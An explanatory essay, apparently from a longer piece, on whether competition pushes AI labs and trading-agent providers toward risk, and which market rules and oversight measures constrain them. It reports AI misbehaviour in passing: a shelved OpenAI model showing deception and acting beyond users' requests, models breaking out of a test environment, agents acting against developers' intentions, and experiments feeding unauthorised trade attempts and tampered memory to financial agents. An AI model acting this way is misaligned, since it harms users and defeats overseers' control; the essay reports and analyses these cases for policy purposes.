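Starting in 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause. In February 2026, the company replaced the policy with a version that dropped its commitment to halt development if its safeguards fell short. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually cautious, argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is close to the reasoning in the launch game.

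OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. Its newer statement of principles leaves out this promise.

Other revisions have made the rules stricter. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that shows how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now considers its original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any of the most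 advanced training runs. Competition may have influenced the rules, but the law and the serious accident in July did too.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They know how their companies make decisions, but any who could have decided differently also have a reason to blame competition.

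A few AI company employees have resigned and criticized their employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

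The resignations are evidence that some well-informed people thought the companies were taking too much risk. They are weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because a company without close rivals could also have a bad safety culture. More than a thousand colleagues of those who resigned shared the worry about speed but signed a statement instead of leaving.

### Models that companies held back

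Companies sometimes decide against launching a finished model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). These are serious faults in a product meant to work unsupervised.

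OpenAI had already slowed down in August. It paused one kind of training on the models it meant to release next for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also stopped many research projects until it could move them to more secure systems. It wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays".

These decisions show that a company can give up some of its lead for safety, but the product delays were short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model with a "Critical" ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI released the model that same month with stronger safeguards. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the pace of OpenAI's releases as "breakneck", with two more models following within weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to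 the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The shelved model had been planned for October, so the decision delayed OpenAI by roughly a month.

OpenAI may also have had less to lose from delaying its next model than assumed in the table. It had just released one of the strongest models available, and it already had more demand than it could serve, so a delay might not have lost it many customers. Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that heavy use of Astra led the company to stop accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription.

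OpenAI probably also had more to lose by launching than before. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its August slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. Another incident like the one at Hugging Face would have been far more damaging than the first. That would put OpenAI in the higher-liability version of the launch game, where waiting is the profitable choice. Its restraint therefore doesn't refute the argument about competition, but it does contradict the idea that competition overrides everything else.

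Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview is a better test because it came in April 2026, before the summer's incidents. Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

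That lead may help to explain the restraint. In the race model, the leader can take more precautions when the second team is far behind. No rival was about to sell an equally capable hacking model, so Anthropic risked losing fewer customers by waiting. On 9 June, about two months later, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The initial restriction gave software makers a head start on repairs, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a rival were a week away from launching.

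The launch game also predicts that firms should want a rule that makes everyone wait, even if none of them will wait alone. This prediction is easier to test. In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. Curi, Mills and Fried titled their report *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026), Cheng wrote that the major companies rarely agree on something so critical, but that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

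Such requests are consistent with the game, but a company near the front would also benefit from a pause that kept its competitors behind it. Agreement may be difficult even among companies that sincerely want it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will discover how hard it is to slow AI progress at all, let alone get every leading developer to do so together.

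### Driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis also compete to expand, and their mistakes happen on public streets. In August 2023, California allowed two rivals, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over.

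California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident. It judged the cars unsafe for the public and found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. In the launch game, this outcome corresponds to a liability large enough to eliminate the profit from launching.

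It is unclear how much competition contributed to what happened at Cruise. The company was expanding quickly and Waymo was its main rival, but a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The threat of losing its permits also did not prevent the accident, though losing them afterwards ended the service.

Waymo received a milder penalty on 11 November 2026, when California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the ban followed incidents in which several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets,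 where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

The police saw what the cars did, so the regulator could act before anyone got hurt. It could also ban only the riskier part of the service. An AI agent's mistaken trade is harder to notice, since the order looks like any other and the customer may blame a loss on bad luck. The service is also harder to stop, because the company that runs the model, the broker and the customer each control part of it.

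The two industries also assign losses differently. People injured in a crash can claim against the company that runs the taxi. The brokers that opened their accounts to agents in 2026 generally have terms that make customers responsible for their agents' trades. A broker's expected liability per launch is therefore likely to be lower than a taxi company's, unless a court or regulator overrides those terms.

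### Do reputation, liability and customers restrain firms already?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that caution is good for business, because being technically ahead will matter little if people and institutions don't trust AI enough to adopt it. Banks and fund managers are cautious, which supports his argument. A developer that wants their business has to show that its agents stay within their limits, and it could lose many large contracts if one agent misbehaves.

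Competition rewards careful firms best when buyers can tell a careful product from a careless one. A bank can test an agent for months and demand to see its records, but someone who connects an agent to a small brokerage account can mostly compare only prices, features and recent profits. If careful testing adds 10% to the price and that customer can't see the difference, the careful firm loses the sale. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, such as investors who sell when other people's agents have caused prices to fall.

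Liability can protect strangers, but only up to what the firm can pay. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 40, and the firm is worth only 10. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is 1 instead of 4. In the launch game, a firm would then earn 7 by launching alone and 2 by launching alongside its rival, so both firms would again choose to launch. A small company may therefore take risks that a large one avoids. The injured person must also prove who caused the harm, which is easier after a car crash than after a fall in share prices.

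OpenAI itself doesn't think market forces are enough, since Lehane calls for mandatory national safety requirements. This is notable because OpenAI would have to obey them, although a large company can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor can.

Competition has benefits that the race model leaves out. In that model it is usually safer for teams to merge, but a company with the only powerful AI could charge what it liked and would face little pressure to correct its mistakes. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an interest in this claim because it is one of the competitors, but competition among brokers also benefits customers, and is part of the reason they pay nothing extra to connect an agent.

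Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. According to Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until they made no mistakes, many of the avoided crashes would probably have happened. The company made this comparison itself, and its cars still have faults. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that one of two recent recalls had no fix yet.

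Delay can also do harm in computer security. Lehane cites the idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use the strongest models before attackers get them. A developer that keeps such a model to itself for a year prevents others from misusing it, but also leaves unrepaired flaws that attackers may later find with another developer's model.

No comparable benefit has emerged for agents that trade on their own judgement, since most of those in public tests lost money. In the launch game, the two firms earn a total of 10 if both wait. If both launch early, they earn a total of 6 and outsiders lose 6, for a net gain of zero. Launching early would therefore be better overall than waiting only if early access were worth more than 10 to users, beyond what they pay for it. A convenient way to place orders is unlikely to be worth that much if the agents are faulty, but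 an agent that reliably stopped people from borrowing too much might be.

Firms can lose less business while they test a system by releasing it in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first. A broker could let agents trade a few hundred dollars of shares without leverage for six months before it allowed options or larger sums. Its customers would get most of the convenience immediately, and the broker would learn about common faults while the losses they caused were small. Rare faults might not appear in that time, and a rival that offered everything on the first day could still attract the customers who trade most.

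## Which rules and technical limits work?

A rule that binds every firm can keep careful firms from losing customers to less careful rivals. Financial markets already have many such rules, and regulators wrote or tightened several after the crash of 2010. Some act on a single order before it reaches the exchange. Others stop one firm's program, pause trading in one share or halt the whole market. They differ in which failures they can stop, and each needs someone to operate it.

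### Checks on each order

Some US brokers used to let fast traders send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC ended this in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. A broker must now run automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. The checks must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must control the checks itself, so a customer can't loosen them. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

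The rule did not prevent Knight Capital's loss in August 2012, because the firm had not connected its limit to its order software. Regulators can't inspect every connection at every broker, so they may find a missing one only after it has cost somebody money.

The rule also protects the broker and the market more than the customer. Suppose an agent buys and sells its owner's whole $10,000 once a day and loses 10 basis points to the spread each time. The owner loses about $210 over 21 trading days, although no order was too large or oddly priced. Checking orders one at a time also can't detect many agents making the same trade, so 1,500 agents could each sell $5,000 of the same share and every order would pass.

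The main advantage of a pre-trade check for AI agents is that it runs outside the model, so nothing the agent reads can change it. Ren and colleagues review an experiment with 36 attempts to get an unauthorised action past a financial agent. An agent without a separate check accepted all 36, and one with the rules written into its instructions accepted 20. In another design, the agent could only propose a trade, and ordinary software checked the proposal against the owner's limits and approvals before issuing a single-use code for exactly that trade. This design accepted none of the 36 attempts and allowed all eight legitimate requests.

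The experiment was small, and its designers present it only as a demonstration of the mechanism. Still, a broker could build it with existing technology. tastytrade's codes are similar, but they don't establish what the owner allowed. Even the experiment's stricter design would not stop an agent from buying 100 shares because of a fake headline if its owner had authorised purchases of that size.

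### Testing and kill switches

In the European Union, firms that use trading algorithms must follow RTS 6, a set of technical rules in force since January 2018. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, then introduce it with limits on, for example, the number of shares it trades and the value of its orders. The firm must also check once a year that its systems can cope with twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.

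One requirement is that firms count how often a strategy has run, and that the system switch itself off after a set number of repetitions until a named employee turns it back on. Knight's Power Peg code, which turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, would have reached any sensible limit within seconds.

The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU, so Citigroup's London business already had to follow them when its mistaken order reached the market in 2022. That case showed that alerts help only if somebody acts on them.

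A kill switch also depends on someone deciding to use it. RTS 6 requires every firm to have one that can immediately cancel all its waiting orders on every exchange. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would have lost about $50 million instead of more than $460 million, assuming the loss grew steadily. But its staff would have needed an instruction to use the switch first and look for the fault afterwards.

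The switch cancels orders but does not close positions, so Knight would still have had to sell the unwanted shares it had bought in those five minutes. If many firms stop their programs together, their offers to buy disappear, as many offers did in May 2010.

It's less clear who should control the kill switch for an agent that trades from a customer's account. The customer may be asleep, and the company that runs the model can cut the agent off but can't cancel orders already waiting at the exchange. Only the broker can both refuse new orders and cancel the old ones. At Interactive Brokers, withdrawing an agent's access stops new orders but leaves pending ones in place.

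### Price bands for single shares

After shares sold for a cent in the flash crash, US exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares, and in 2013 they began to replace these with price bands. Software calculates a share's average price over the past five minutes, and trades must stay within a set percentage of that average. For most large companies the limit is 5% for most of the day, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the cheapest offer to sell falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction.

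The price band moves with the average price, so it slows a fall but doesn't limit how far the price can drop in total. A share that drops by 5% four times, with the average catching up each time, has lost 18.5%.

The bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after Chinese shares had fallen by more than 8% overnight. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Most of the pauses were in the funds.

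Funds were vulnerable because market makers price them from the shares they hold. A fund that holds 500 shares should cost about as much as those shares. If the fund gets cheaper than the shares, a market maker can buy the fund and sell the shares, which closes the gap. That morning many shares had not started trading or were paused, so market makers did not know what the funds were worth and could not offset their risk. They withdrew or bid very low, the funds fell to the bottom of their own price bands, and trading in the funds paused too. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, while the largest fund tracking the same index was never down by more than 7.8%. An investor with a holding in the first fund worth $10,000 before the fall, whose stop-loss order sold it at the low, received about $7,500 for a portfolio worth more than $9,000.

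Price bands can stop absurd prices in one share, but pausing shares one at a time can disturb everything whose price depends on them. If a reopening auction can't match buyers with sellers within its price limits, exchanges now extend the pause and widen the limits instead of reopening at a bad price.

Trading pauses work much better against a hoax about a single company. After a false press release about Emulex in 2000, Nasdaq halted trading in the shares, which gave the company time to deny the story, and the price then recovered most of its loss. A pause might also be more effective against the agents that Wang and Saxena simulated, since they sold one company's shares in response to one headline. But it helps only if the agents use the time to check the headline. An agent that has already stored the conclusion that the company is in trouble would keep selling after the reopening auction.

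### Halting the whole market

The US introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. The present version compares the S&P 500 with its previous close. China began its own version in January 2016, based on an index of 300 large companies:

| | United States | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First halt | 7% fall: 15 minutes | 5% rise or fall: 15 minutes |
| Second halt | 13% fall: 15 minutes | 7% rise or fall: rest of the day |
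| Third halt | 20% fall: rest of the day | None |

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, Chinese shares fell by 5% and trading stopped. After it resumed, the fall reached 7% in about seven minutes, which closed the market until Tuesday. On Thursday the fall from 5% to 7% took about two minutes, and the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

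Economists had warned of such a "magnet effect", in which the approach of a trading halt speeds up selling. Suppose a fund needs cash today and will have to borrow if the market closes before it sells, at a cost of 4% of the value of its shares. If the chance of a closure is 10%, the fund should accept a price up to 0.4% lower (10% of 4%) to sell immediately, and if the chance is 80%, up to 3.2% lower. Each fund that sells at a discount moves the index closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of a closure for the next fund.

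China's regulator accepted that this had happened to some extent, but denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the fall. Investors were also worried about a weaker currency, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so shares might have fallen sharply on those days anyway.

Evidence from other markets is mixed on the magnet effect, in which prices move faster towards a limit or trading halt as they get close to it. In October 1997, US exchanges halted trading after the Dow had lost 350 points. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market early. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz studied the New York Stock Exchange that day and found signs that traders had hurried to act before a halt. In Taiwan, where shares had a daily limit of 7%, David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices clearly accelerated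 towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led only to a short auction.

The best recent test was in March 2020, when US exchanges halted trading four times in eight trading days. The index never fell the 13% needed to trigger a second halt on the same day, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect. Its members had an interest in defending the system they run, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. Someone who doesn't sell before a 15-minute halt can sell soon afterwards, and after a 7% fall the next threshold is still six points away. In China, the second threshold was only two points beyond the first, and reaching it ended trading for the day.

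A trading halt can stop a fall driven by a temporary shortage of buyers, as the five-second pause in the futures market did in 2010, but it can't remove the reason for selling. An investor who must sell to repay a loan will still have to sell when trading resumes. South Korea's index fell further after its halt in June 2026.

Halts also apply to all orders alike. To use a circuit breaker that stopped only AI agents, an exchange would need to know which orders came from them. EU rules already require trading firms to label orders that their own algorithms generate. But if a customer's agent sends an order through an ordinary brokerage account, the label may not distinguish it from an order the customer typed.

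### Auctions instead of a race

Circuit breakers rarely trigger, but traders race to be first about once a minute in each large UK share. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, which would treat all orders arriving within, say, a tenth of a second as simultaneous. The exchange would then execute all trades at the single price at which the most shares can change hands.

In the earlier example of sniping, the fastest trader buys a fund for $100.10 after news from Chicago has made it worth $100.50. In an auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel before the interval ends. A rival whose connection is ten millionths of a second faster than the market maker's benefits only if the news arrives in the last ten millionths of a second of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of its length. Even then, arriving first doesn't win the shares. Several rivals have to outbid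 each other for them, so the price rises towards $100.50 and the market maker loses little.

The reform would stop the charge on ordinary investors that Aquilina and colleagues put at about half a basis point. It wouldn't prevent a crash, because an auction with many sellers and few buyers still produces a low price. It also wouldn't give a person, or even a language model, enough time to approve an order in a tenth of a second.

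Exchanges would have to run the auctions, but they sell fast data feeds and space next to their computers, which would be worth much less without the race. Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim have argued that a new exchange could succeed with auctions but that existing ones have little reason to start them. Requiring all exchanges to hold auctions would solve this, but it would force the change on everyone before anyone had tried it at that scale.

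Traders object that they could no longer be sure of completing two linked trades together. Someone trying to buy a fund in New York and sell futures in Chicago might succeed in one auction and fail in the other, and would then bear the risk until the next one. Traders may also start racing to submit orders at the last moment, especially if the exchange publishes a provisional price.

Experience so far doesn't settle whether frequent auctions work. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds for years, but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. In Europe, Cboe runs auctions that last at most a tenth of a second, but continuous trading goes on alongside them, so a fast trader can still profit from an outdated offer there.

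### Where AI agents fit badly

Most of these rules work on orders, so they apply to an AI agent as much as to any other trader. Rules about how firms test and document their software are harder to apply. Ren and colleagues identify three assumptions behind those rules:

- The logic of a decision is written down, so a reviewer can inspect it.
- The firm's books, which it compares with outside records every day, show the state of the system.
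- A version that has passed its tests will do the same thing with the same inputs until the firm deliberately changes it.

A language-model agent can break all three. The reasons it gives for a trade may not be the real ones. It keeps its own memory, which can contain a false belief that doesn't appear in any account. It can also give different answers to the same question, and the company that hosts the model may update it without telling the firm that tested it.

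In one study that Ren and colleagues review, researchers ran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The leading models repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but right only 20% to 42% of the time. So an investigator who reruns a suspicious trade and gets a different decision can't tell whether the inputs changed, the model changed, or the agent chose differently.

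Existing records might show that an account bought 1,000 shares at 10:14, but not why. To explain the purchase, an investigator needs to know what the agent had read and when, what reasoning it gave, how the order relates to what the owner wanted, which version of the model was running and whether a person intervened. The most complete of the studies that Ren and colleagues examined recorded three of these five things.

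Record-keeping rules don't fill the gap. US brokers must store electronic records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, but the rules don't settle whether an agent's instructions and memory count as records. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include algorithmic trading.

Better records could stop a fault from continuing, though they would not prevent the first bad trade. In one experiment, tampering with an agent's stored information led to a loss of 61% while its risk controls failed to respond. Comparing the agent's record of its holdings with the broker's statement every day might have revealed some kinds of tampering early. Firms that wait for losses before checking could miss a compromised agent, because in another study the median successful attack on a group of trading agents caused no financial loss.

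The main US guidance for banks on testing models does not cover these agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators in April, replaced the 2011 guidance. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should still apply their general risk management to these models. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

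The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers, so the exclusion matters less than it seems. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. But banks have no standard to follow for testing trading agents, and each may choose its own.

FINRA, which supervises US brokers, has been more direct. According to Ren and colleagues, its December 2025 annual oversight report defines AI agents and identifies the new risk that they may act beyond the user's authority or intent. FINRA expects testing, monitoring and human oversight. These expectations seem to concern the agents that brokers use themselves. It is less clear what they require when a customer connects another company's agent. Robinhood, for example, says it does not supervise such agents.

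### The Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board

The Bank of England has so far chosen to study AI agents before writing rules for them. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published in April, reports that the committee, which monitors threats to financial stability, found little evidence that firms used advanced AI in core trading and investment. One reason was that firms considered the models too unpredictable for the likely gain. The committee expected this to change as the technology improved, perhaps quickly.

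The committee also made an economic case for public rules, arguing that firms that deploy agents may ignore externalities, such as a market more prone to sharp moves, so even a well-run firm may not be cautious enough. It asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) argued that relying on a person to approve everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. She raised two other possibilities to explore in simulations, but did not propose either. Developers might build public goals, such as stable markets, into what an agent tries to achieve. Authorities might also need a market-wide equivalent of a circuit breaker or kill switch for when faulty AI models cause a collapse.

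Building public goals into trading agents could reduce the crowding that limits on single orders don't prevent. But a firm would lose money if its agent held back while others sold first, so every firm would need to adopt the change, and someone would have to check that it had worked. A switch to shut off AI trading across the market would require AI agents' orders to be labeled, and many now aren't. It would also shut off the agents that were buying.

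By November the committee was more concerned. It pointed to recent incidents in which agents had acted against their developers' intentions, and called for robust access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by outside specialists. The UK has a regime for overseeing suppliers that many financial firms depend on, but the Bank of England judged that it would only partly address the risks from advanced AI. From March 2027, firms will have to report their important suppliers. These reports could show regulators how many firms depend on the same model provider, but not whether the agents built on that provider's models hold the same shares.

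The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities but can't bind them. In June, it consulted on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026). These range from board oversight to the choice of models and data, as Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) summarises. For AI agents, the draft recommended limits on what they can do and human approval for high-risk actions, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*.

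The final version, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. The board also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change seems wise because the models in Biancotti and colleagues' fraud simulation did not respond to governance as an employee might.

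Triggers are a reasonable answer to Breeden's objection. A firm could let an agent make small trades alone but require a person's approval for any order above 5% of the account, any borrowing and any asset the agent has never traded before. That person would then see few enough requests to read each one properly. The firm has to set the triggers, and ordinary software should enforce them, because an agent that decides which orders are risky may misjudge the ones that most need approval. Triggers would catch a large mistake by one agent, but not thousands of agents each selling a small amount at once.

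### Voluntary commitments in the United States

Financial regulators supervise banks and brokers, but not the companies that develop the models. In the US, six of those companies accepted some commitments in an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as continued self-regulation, based on internal controls and independent audits.

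The accord initially had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

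Audits of AI developers could help with failures that start in the model, such as deception or a tendency to exceed instructions. Brokers and their customers can't easily test for these, and one fault may affect every agent that runs on the model. An auditor is much less likely to notice that a trading platform's settings allow too much leverage, or that thousands of customers' agents would sell in response to the same headline.

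The companies being audited choose their auditors and can decide how much to show them. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report relied entirely on the company's own document. The timetable sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract while its customers keep using models that no auditor has yet examined.
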